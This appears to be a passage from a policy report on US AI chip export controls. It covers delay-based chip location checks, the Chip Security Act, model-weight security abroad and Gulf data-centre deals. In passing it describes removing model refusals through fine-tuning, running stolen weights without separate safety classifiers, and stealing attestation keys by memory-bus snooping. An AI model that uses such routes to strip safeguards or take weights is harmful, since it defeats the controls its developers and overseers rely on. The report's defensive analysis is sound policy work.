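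Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to travel from the server to the chip and back, each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres between them. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, and if it takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres.

Suppose a server in Singapore checks the location of a chip that should be in Johor, just across the strait. Hainan, in the far south of China, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so a signal would take at least 19 milliseconds to travel there and back by fibre. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip isn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Radio signals are faster, travelling through air at about 300 kilometres a millisecond, but even they could go no farther than 1,500 kilometres and back in that time.

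A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is ambiguous because the chip might be in China, or the signal might have met a congested cable or taken a detour through another city. An inspector would have to try again from other servers or check in person.

The margin is much smaller near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a reply that reaches a server there in 3 milliseconds could have come from either country. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the method's median accuracy at about 100 kilometres (60 miles), which it calls "near perfect country-level accuracy". Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a more recent CSET figure of about 30 kilometres (20 miles)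 at best. Either would be accurate enough to distinguish Johor from China. In northern Vietnam, inspectors would need servers close to the data centre and might still have a few doubtful cases.

GPS is more precise, but a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellite signals. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges the delay method harder to falsify and precise enough for export enforcement. But the method depends on the key staying inside the chip. If somebody extracted the key, a computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

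The method looks fairly cheap. A former Intel firmware engineer says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia could add it through an update with little work, and the article cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could achieve good accuracy worldwide. Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. CSET found it more cost-effective than physical inspections but recommended keeping a small number of inspections.

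Inspections are still useful, partly because a missed location check doesn't show whether the chip is broken, unplugged or in another country. If every registered chip had to respond to a check once a month, BIS could send its few officers to the sites where many chips had stopped responding. The checks would have to continue, because a successful one proves only where the chip was at that moment.

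The method also can't show who is using the chip. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance reportedly uses in Malaysia would pass a location check because they are where they are supposed to be. The ministry's chips in the earlier example would also pass, even while the ministry was using them to read exiles' letters.

### Nvidia's own software

By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. That month, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the software as optional and said customers would install it themselves. It became part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of chips, which has been generally available since May 2026.

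According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on the customer's servers collects operating data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program is open source and can read data but not change settings. It works with Nvidia's three latest chip families. For the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. TecnoAndroid doesn't list this feature for the older Hopper family, which includes the H100s and H200s involved in several of the smuggling cases.

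On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. The timing reflected political pressure. The board had recently reinstated the chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned 11 days earlier over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Huang was due to testify to Congress that week.

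Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, which represent perhaps 1 percent of the computing power sold between 2022 and 2025. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement, and it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Nvidia could still enforce the announced requirement by refusing to sell more chips. An American reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that his company would gladly install the software if this helped it get approval for new orders. A growing cloud company has the same reason to comply, but a front company that intends to pass its chips on and close does not. The requirement covers only cloud providers, so it may not apply to the front company.

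### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable.

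This doesn't necessarily mean location software. A July 2025 draft that the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) sets out gives the Commerce Department several options:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- certificates from a US company that it keeps secure control of the chips and can account for them all
- location checks using signal delay
- other mechanisms that the department finds suitable

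The committee's version kept this choice. If Commerce chose only audits, it would depend on inspectors again. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which would give a dishonest buyer time to prepare, instead of random ones. She is right about the wording, but Commerce could still require surprise visits in its regulations.

An earlier version would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. None of this would cover chips already in China, because the requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip.

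The industry's main trade group, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia hasn't confirmed Foster's account. Nvidia's decision to require its own software weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though a tool for cooperative customers is easier to build than one that withstands a determined smuggler.

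By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports that on December 3 the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other chip export measures. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for more than half a century.

### Chips that need permission to run

The Act would help the government find a diverted chip, but not turn it off. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter law in 2027. Infobae reports that operators of advanced chips would need a licence, and that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

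Such a control could give each chip a permission that expires. The chip's maker or a government agency would renew the permission only if the chip was registered and passed a location check. The issuer would sign each renewal with a secret key, and the chip would not run without a valid signature. Similarly, Google's on-premises version of Gemini already shuts down after 30 minutes without a connection.

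If each permission lasted 90 days, 15,000 diverted B200s could finish a training run of about 10^26 operations before they stopped. With seven-day permissions, they could complete less than a tenth of that run. But a seven-day limit would also shut down a legitimate data centre that lost its connection for a week, perhaps while it was running software for a hospital or a bank.

The renewal key would be an attractive target because a thief could use it to keep smuggled chips running. An attacker who disabled the renewal service could eventually stop legitimate customers' chips. Nvidia has campaigned against such controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

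Supporters of the Chip Security Act say this criticism doesn't apply to their bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill prohibits kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring them. Under that wording, Commerce couldn't use the Act to demand a kill switch, but a chip maker could still add one voluntarily and a later law could require one.

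Foreign buyers may not find the distinction reassuring. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Kellerman asks in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* whether other countries can accept the risk of chips that the United States is able to track and disable. A buyer that trusts the current US administration might still worry about a later one, or about a dispute unrelated to smuggling.

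Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that the US should give companies better access to allied and neutral markets if their chips have features that reduce misuse, so that manufacturers compete to improve those features. BIS tried a version of this in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, which required foreign data centres seeking one kind of approval to show that their chips hadn't left the country. Buyers could then decide whether easier access to chips was worth the extra checks.

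With expiring permissions, the buyer would own the hardware but need the supplier's continuing consent to use it. The supplier could end access but, like the developer of a sealed model, could not see what the buyer used the hardware for.

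## Can weights be placed abroad without losing control of them?

An inspector with an accurate list of chips can discover that a smuggled one is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may never learn that a second copy exists. The developer also has no way to shut that copy down.

### A terabyte in thirteen minutes

A trillion weights (also called parameters) take up about one terabyte at one byte each. The 10-gigabit connection in the earlier example could transfer them in a little over 13 minutes. Unit 8200 reportedly moved up to 8,000 times as much data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre in 2025.

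Bigger models don't offer much protection. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists four Chinese models with at least two trillion parameters. In September 2026, Alibaba declared plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The same connection would transfer even a 10-trillion-parameter model in about two and a quarter hours.

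A developer can require a partner by contract to delete the weights when their agreement ends, but nobody can verify the partner's statement that it has done so. An inspector would have to search every drive the partner owns and every drive it might have given to someone else. The developer could make small changes to the weights in each partner's copy to trace a leak to its source, but it still couldn't get the file back. It can withhold the next version, which gives it more leverage as the old model falls behind newer ones, though the old model would remain useful for simpler tasks such as translating letters.

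If the ministry in the earlier example receives the weights, it can run the model on exiles' letters without creating a record outside its own building. It can retrain the model on its archive of intercepted mail until the model handles the exiles' slang and nicknames. It can also give a copy to the secret police of a neighbouring country, which the developer has never dealt with. Some developers allow hosted customers limited retraining, but the retrained copy stays on the developer's servers.

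The ministry can also remove the model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on published weights, notes that users can get around built-in safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples). Other safeguards are separate from the weights. The classifiers that monitor requests to Claude Fable 5 are separate AI systems, so a thief who took only Fable's weights could run the model without them. Because Fable 5 shares an underlying model with the more restricted Mythos 5, the thief might also gain many of Mythos's capabilities.

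The weights file doesn't contain everything a partner would need to build the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the know-how behind a model is spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese developers that publish their weights generally keep their training code and data private. Installing a model abroad can still leak some of this knowledge, because the developer has to send software that runs the model efficiently and perhaps engineers to maintain it. According to RAND, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some insights.

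### A copy in the supplier's own building

A supplier can place weights abroad in a data centre that it runs. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government promote this kind of service in countries that aren't close allies. It argues that an American operator can check who its customers are, record basic patterns of computing use and revoke access, all of which a chip seller gives up.

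The operator's staff may be able to read the weights, so the operator has to guard against its own technicians as well as the host state. One defence is to limit how much data can leave the site. Suppose the site sends out a million answers a day at 3 kilobytes each, or 3 gigabytes in total. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at that amount, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 11 months to send out a terabyte. A developer could make theft over the network very slow without slowing ordinary service much. The cap would not stop a technician from walking out with a drive, or police from seizing the servers under a court order.

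IFP also suggests confidential computing for partners who worry that an American operator will read their data. The operator could then still identify the customer, count chip-hours and end the service, but it couldn't read a suspicious request. That is less oversight than readers might expect from IFP's argument for American-run clouds.

### Unlocking weights on somebody else's machine

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory. Encrypting the weights on the disk therefore protects them only until the server loads them. Confidential computing, described earlier, keeps the memory encrypted too, and the machine gets the key to the weights only after it passes remote attestation. The details vary between products, but the check usually works like this:

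1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside the chip and issues a certificate that lets others verify its signatures.
2. When the machine starts the protected area, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads there. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The developer's key service sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
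4. The software in the protected area creates a temporary pair of keys, one for locking data and one for unlocking it. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprint, the random number and the locking key.
5. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprint against its list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the service uses the temporary key to lock the key to the weights, and sends it. Only the protected area can unlock it.

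If the ministry's administrator alters the software so that it saves a copy of the weights, the fingerprint changes and the service withholds the key.

Attestation identifies the running software but can't show that it is free of bugs, so a flaw in an approved version could leak the weights even if every fingerprint matched. The ministry can also collect the model's answers and use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic caught distillation by comparing accounts, prompts and payment records, but a developer can't do that if its customer keeps all the records.

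The weights are harder to protect from a host who can open the machine. Data travels between the processor and its memory over wires on a circuit board, and someone with basic tools can insert a small device that records it. The recorded data is encrypted, but some processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so repeated patterns can reveal what the processor is doing and, eventually, its secret keys. Academic researchers have demonstrated such attacks on commercial processors with inexpensive equipment.

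The signing key is the most valuable thing to steal this way. With it, an attacker can make an ordinary computer sign reports as if it were the sealed machine. The key service then sends the key that decrypts the weights to a computer whose memory the attacker can read. Stealing the signing key from one machine is enough to get the whole model.

A developer can make this harder by serving only registered machines, installing sensors that erase the keys if someone opens the case, or sending inspectors. Manufacturers can cancel the certificates of chips they know are compromised. These measures may well stop a thief who has an hour alone in the server room, but a host government has as long as it likes and can buy identical machines to practise on. If it succeeds, the developer may see no reason to cancel anything, because the sealed machine keeps working as before.

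### Machines the supplier can't reach

Google sells several arrangements that let customers use its technology outside its ordinary cloud, and they leave Google with very different powers over it. The connected server described earlier stops running Gemini after 30 minutes without a link to Google, while other arrangements can run much longer.

Google Cloud Dedicated is a separate local copy of Google's cloud that another company operates. In France the operator is S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence and technology company Thales. Google Cloud (2026) announced a German version that a new Thales company will run. Local staff handle everything from physical security to technical support, and standard Google operators have no direct access, according to Google Cloud. The local operator also keeps the security logs and approves whatever enters or leaves.

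In November 2026 Google said it planned to offer Gemini on this system, but gave no launch date. 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, reports that the local operator can block updates and keep the system running for up to 12 months after losing all contact with Google. If these terms apply to Gemini, an American order like the 18-day one in June 2026 could begin and end without interrupting the service, which a European hospital would welcome. But if Google discovered a customer misusing Gemini, it would have to persuade the local operator to act or wait up to a year.

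The system also lets customers keep their main encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. These keys protect customers' data from Google, but Google would need a separate safeguard to protect its weights from the local operator, a business partner that controls the building and the machines.

Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* describes the company's air-gapped platform as "designed to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The customer can choose another company to operate it. Google Cloud (2025) announced that a NATO agency, the NCIA, would use the platform to keep its most sensitive data under its direct control.

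*Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google added a Gemini search tool to its air-gapped cloud in October 2026. Defence and intelligence users can search their own text, audio and video with it. An intelligence unit could therefore search a million recorded calls for people planning a protest, and no record of the search would leave the building. When reporters raised the alarm about Unit 8200, Microsoft could at least examine storage bills and emails. A supplier of an air-gapped system would have only its sales records and whatever its technicians remembered.

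An air gap also complicates attestation. A machine with no outside link can't get permission to unlock the weights from a key service in California, so the encrypted weights and the means of unlocking them must both be in the customer's building. The developer could issue permissions that expire after, say, 90 days, and have a courier bring new ones. This would work only if the machine had a clock that the customer couldn't set back, and if the customer accepted the risk that a missed delivery would switch off its system. Defence ministries buy air-gapped machines largely to avoid that kind of dependence.

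The difference between these products is easy to miss in an announcement. The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) reports that Google told Indian customers they could run Gemini entirely on their own infrastructure, and that it would process requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash inside India. Both offers keep the computing in India, but only the first puts a copy of the weights in the customer's building. Under the second, Google still runs the model.

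| Arrangement | Who could read the weights? | Do usage records reach the developer? | Can access lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre abroad that the supplier runs | Supplier's staff; the host state, if it seized the site and broke the protections | Volumes, yes; content depends on the contract | Yes, at once |
| Connected server on the customer's premises | The customer, if it broke the seal | Customer keeps them | Yes, after 30 minutes without a connection |
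| Google Cloud Dedicated (Gemini planned) | Local operator, if it broke any seal | Local operator keeps them | Not for up to 12 months |
| Air-gapped server | The customer, if it broke any seal | No | Only if the developer built in an expiry |
| Weights handed over | The partner | No | No |

### How strong an attacker?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides a scale for judging how well a site protects weights. The report, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises, identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and defines five security levels. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that a site could probably stop:

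| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

The highest security level, SL5, is still more of a goal than a description of existing data centres. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. They assume attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach this level, which suggests that American developers have not yet done so.

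This scale is useful for foreign deployments because a supplier using it has to name the attacker it is worried about. A foreign intelligence service has to break into a data centre in Virginia over the network or recruit an insider, but if the data centre is in its own capital, it can order the local staff to cooperate and can cut the cameras. Defences that would earn a site SL4 at home may therefore not stop even a moderately skilled host government. The abandoned Diffusion Rule set security standards for facilities abroad that stored controlled weights, but a host government that wanted the weights would still have had these advantages.

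Each additional site also raises the risk of theft. If a thief had a 2 percent chance of stealing the weights from any one site in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 percent with ten sites and 33 percent with twenty. This calculation assumes the sites are independent, but they would probably run the same software, so a single flaw could expose all of them at once.

A supplier may accept the risk of theft with a close ally, because a NATO agency that stole a model would endanger its access to later ones and cause a scandal inside the alliance. The supplier would then be relying more on the ally's interests and honesty than on encryption, as it would if it handed over the weights.

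### After publication

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights for anyone to download on July 27. From then on, Moonshot could close accounts on its own service, but anybody with enough chips could run the model without an account. People have downloaded copies of Alibaba's popular Qwen models more than a billion times, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

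Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control in this way, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Limiting the supply of chips does little to stop people running a model. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model barely fits on one server and runs comfortably on two. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can rent about 750 of these chips before the data centre's suppliers need a licence, which is enough to run more than 40 copies on two servers each. Chip controls matter more for serving the model to millions of people or training its successor.

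Governments can also act against particular users and companies. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that end-use rules can cover items that are not on any control list. Such a licence requirement could plausibly stop an American firm from helping a foreign intelligence service retrain a published model, though it couldn't stop the service from downloading the model. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought in July 2026 that the Trump administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. A listing might deprive a developer of American chips for its next model, but its published models would stay in circulation.

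The strongest control comes before publication, and China has proposed one. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry published draft rules that would require a licence to export the weights and private technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk, the rules would cover any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. No Chinese model met the compute threshold when the draft came out, since the largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. The parameter threshold would cover models like Kimi K3, though developers could avoid it by keeping models just under two trillion parameters.

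Beijing's draft treats leasing and transfer differently. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that running a covered model on foreign infrastructure would count as an export, but serving foreign customers through an API, website or app would not. Chinese companies that deploy models in their own data centres abroad could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times. American policy moved in almost the opposite direction in 2026. Commerce cut off hosted access to two models in June, then in November tightened controls on rented chips and removed the only control-list entry for unpublished weights. If Beijing adopts its draft, a Chinese developer could need a licence to give its weights to a foreign bank even though an American developer doesn't.

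The Chinese rules would probably not end open publication. Weights that are already public fall outside them, and Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry as promising automatic licences for open-source development. But because companies would have to register, Beijing would learn about new releases in advance and could stop any that worried it. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

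In the United States, a licence for publication would meet stronger objections. A Just Security article opposing blanket bans on software exports argues that controls on open models would make developers check everyone who downloads one, defeating the purpose of open access while doing little about foreign risks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, would rather develop better technical safeguards and common standards, and prepare society for what the models can do. Better safeguards could make misuse harder, but anyone who holds the weights can keep trying to remove those safeguards without the developer monitoring them.

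Controls on weights also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. If a court ruled that weights were speech, the government would have to justify blocking their publication in advance, which American courts rarely allow. The government could more easily justify blocking a private sale of the same weights to a foreign ministry.

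## Who owns, runs and inspects the AI in actual export deals?

The largest American AI export deals are in the Gulf, and each combines several of the arrangements described so far. A local company may own the building, an American one may run the cloud inside it, and a developer may serve its models from there. The supplier can therefore have very different powers over two data halls on the same campus.

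Two companies close to their governments, G42 and Humain, are at the centre of these deals. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for CSET, describes the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 as effectively controlled by the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company.

### Microsoft's cloud in G42's building

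In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and got a seat on its board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Azure. Because G42's past ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies worried US officials, the two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, it is a contract between the companies, negotiated with input from the US and UAE governments.

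In September 2024 the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operates. G42 owns the data centre, and Microsoft runs Azure in a separate area inside it. The export licence limits who may use the chips and for what purposes, and some of these limits relate to China.

The companies haven't released the text of their agreement, but Chavez pieced together some of its terms from public reports:

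- G42 checks its customers and excludes Chinese entities.
- A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter.
- Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

The London clause keeps disputes out of UAE courts. Beyond what the agreement required, G42 removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and began checking business partners against a US government list of restricted parties.

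Outsiders can check some of this, since the sale of a large stake usually leaves records, but not what counts as a breach, how large the penalties are, or whether the committee meets and what it finds. Microsoft also said it had considered a "vault within a vault" to isolate the chips and model weights, but that doesn't show that anyone built one.

The agreement seems to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft operates. It does not appear to cover projects that G42 runs on other technology, or on Microsoft technology that G42 operates itself.

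Suppose the ministry in the earlier example belongs to the UAE and uses this part of Azure. Microsoft could switch off its services to the ministry, as it did with Unit 8200, but it would have the same trouble finding out what the ministry was doing. The reported terms of the agreement mostly concern China. None covers how the UAE's own agencies treat exiles, although Microsoft's general ban on mass surveillance would presumably still apply.

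### Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that people often confuse the two, and that everything beyond the first phase is still only planned.

G42 owns and pays for the site, and its subsidiary Khazna is building it. OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies plan to run the models and cloud services.

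A preliminary agreement between the US and UAE governments reportedly allows the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. G42 would operate 100,000 of them and American companies the other 400,000. Georgia Adamson of the think tank CSIS similarly told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that US cloud companies were operating about 80 percent of the computing capacity going to the UAE.

The recorded approvals are much smaller than that ceiling. The US approved the export of thousands of advanced chips in November 2025, and the UAE's ambassador announced in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026).

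If G42 does get 100,000 chips of its own, they could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, on the assumptions used earlier for Tencent's lease. This is seven times the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

The site could also hold many more chips than the reports mention. A GB300, the Blackwell product planned for Stargate, needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The 100,000 chips reported for the first phase would use about 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate's planned power. Chavez worries about what he calls drift, in which an operator licensed for 100,000 chips adds a few thousand, then more cooling, then another building, and no single step leads American officials to review the whole site again.

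Construction has been slower than G42 promised. In February 2026 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that by summer the UAE would be able to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter (Saseendran, *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*, 2026). In August a Khazna executive said builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment, and that he expected to hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In late October The National still described the first 200 megawatts as due in 2026, and said it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

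The region had also been at war. Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reworking the 5-gigawatt plan into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defences. Smaller, dispersed sites might protect the chips, but inspectors would have more places to visit, and the UAE would have a military reason to keep them out of some.

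### What officials promise about the campus

In October 2025, Chavez expected the export licences for the UAE to ban Chinese technology and staff, require logs and audits, and give American officials the right to inspect. He found no agreement for Stargate like the one between Microsoft and G42.

Since then, officials have mostly described the safeguards in general terms. The November 2025 approval depended on security assurances and a "gold standard" called the Regulated Technology Environment, and the two governments are said to oversee the safeguards jointly. The descriptions omit who inspects the site, how often, and what happens if it fails an inspection, so outsiders can't tell whether the expected right of inspection exists or whether anyone has used it.

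The public statements are also vague about customers. Xiao said the UAE's cables could reach about 4 billion people between Singapore and Milan with a delay of less than a tenth of a second, but that doesn't settle who may buy. Janet Egan of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that it is much harder to make sure customer checks are done properly once another country is responsible for them.

One known large customer is the state oil company ADNOC, which will use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate production and trading under a partnership with OpenAI and G42 announced on November 2, 2026. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026), a Polish-language report, adds that Abu Dhabi investment bodies reached agreements with OpenAI that include the use of AI in public administration. OpenAI could refuse some of these customers' requests because it supplies the model. But ADNOC could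 try a refused task on another system, which it developed with the company AIQ around a 70-billion-parameter language model.

### From licences to a list of approved companies

In July 2026 the US Commerce Department added the UAE to Country Group A:5, which the export rules reserve for trusted partners. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that it was the first Arab country in the group. The change let the UAE government and approved companies get advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, its subsidiary Core42, and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI among the approved companies.

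The November rule exempts preapproved entities from its licence requirement for the UAE, but Holland & Knight doesn't name them. If they are the same companies as in July, a start-up in Dubai needs a licence that G42 doesn't need.

American officials can't attach licence conditions to an exempt company's shipments, so any right to inspect G42's chips has to come from the terms on which Commerce approved G42. Commerce could presumably withdraw the approval, but that would be a poor way to deal with one doubtful customer, because it would hold up all of G42's future purchases and cause a diplomatic row.

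G42 must still observe the November limit on renting to Chinese companies, which equals about 330 B200 chips. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an inspector would be looking for customers who used about a third of 1 percent of the capacity, possibly through shell companies.

### Humain's two deals

Humain announced two large deals in May 2025, with different operators.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Humain agreed to jointly invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone". AWS will run the cloud, and Humain will build and run Saudi language models. When Chavez wrote, the companies hadn't disclosed who would own the building or run it day to day.

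Under the other deal, Nvidia will supply chips for data centres that Humain operates itself, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Saudi officials call this a sovereign asset for training national models. The first chips would need about 36 of the planned 500 megawatts. Humain and Nvidia have spoken of hundreds of thousands of chips within five years.

By October 2025, neither deal had a published security agreement, and Washington and Riyadh had not announced a general framework like the one with the UAE. No licence had been disclosed for Humain's first 18,000 chips, though one may well have followed, as it did for the UAE a month later. Humain should still need licences for its purchases. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule restored the licence requirement for three country groups, including D:4, where Saudi Arabia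 has been since before the Gulf deals.

### Two kinds of licence

The table compares a licence for chips that an American cloud company runs in the Gulf, as Microsoft does, with a licence for chips that a local company owns and runs, as Humain plans to do.

| Power | Chips run by a US cloud company: what the company can do | What Washington can do | Chips owned and run by a local company: what the US seller can do | What Washington can do |
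|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Check its direct customers; rely on its partner for resold access | Demand the company's records | Identify the buyer, but not the buyer's customers | Require customer checks and inspect them, if the licence allows |
| See the use | Measure volumes and timing; read content only if the contract allows | Obtain whatever the company has kept | Nothing, unless the buyer shares data | Read logs, if the licence requires them and the owner keeps them honestly |
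| Refuse a use | Withhold a service or close an account | Order the company to do so | Nothing | Forbid the use and punish a breach afterwards |
| End access | Switch off the service remotely | Order the company to do so | Withhold support and future chips | Revoke the licence and block future shipments |

Washington has more control in the first case mainly because the operator is an American company. The government can send the company an order and expect it to obey, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. American officials can also make demands of a local owner, but the chips will keep running if the owner ignores them.

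In Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, the November rule already exempts American-owned companies from its licence requirement. In return, the US government receives monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The first arrangement still depends on the host country. Chavez warns that its sovereignty over a building may in the end override American influence over what happens inside. But a government that seized the chips would have to run them without the American company's software and support.

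### The American AI Exports Program

Washington negotiated the Gulf deals one at a time, but the American AI Exports Program is supposed to produce ready-made offers for many countries. President Trump ordered the program in July 2025, and in March 2026 the Commerce Department asked consortia of companies to submit proposals by June 30.

Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists five layers in a full package: chips and servers, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health or education. Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. A consortium can include foreign companies unless Chinese owners control them.

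A standing consortium has to offer all five layers. Companies can also form a consortium for a single opportunity and supply only the layers the customer wants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). The commerce secretary chooses the winners after consulting other departments. The winners can get priority in licence reviews, better access to federal loans, and American diplomats to argue for them abroad.

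It isn't clear whether a cloud service run by an American company counts as an export under the program. The president's order lists cloud services as part of the technology, but IFP points out that it doesn't define "deployment", which could mean selling hardware to a foreign customer, running a service for one, or both. The call for proposals doesn't obviously settle this. The 51 percent test concerns where the hardware comes from, so a package could pass regardless of who owned or ran the chips afterwards. Applicants must also describe their business and operating model, according to Edwards (2026), in *Commerce Dept Solicits Proposals for AI Exports Program*. Commerce could use those descriptions to favour American operators.

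IFP favours American-run cloud services and wants Commerce to say explicitly that they qualify. It also proposes that any package giving a foreign country direct access to a lot of computing power meet minimum conditions, such as customer checks, cybersecurity rules and anti-smuggling measures.

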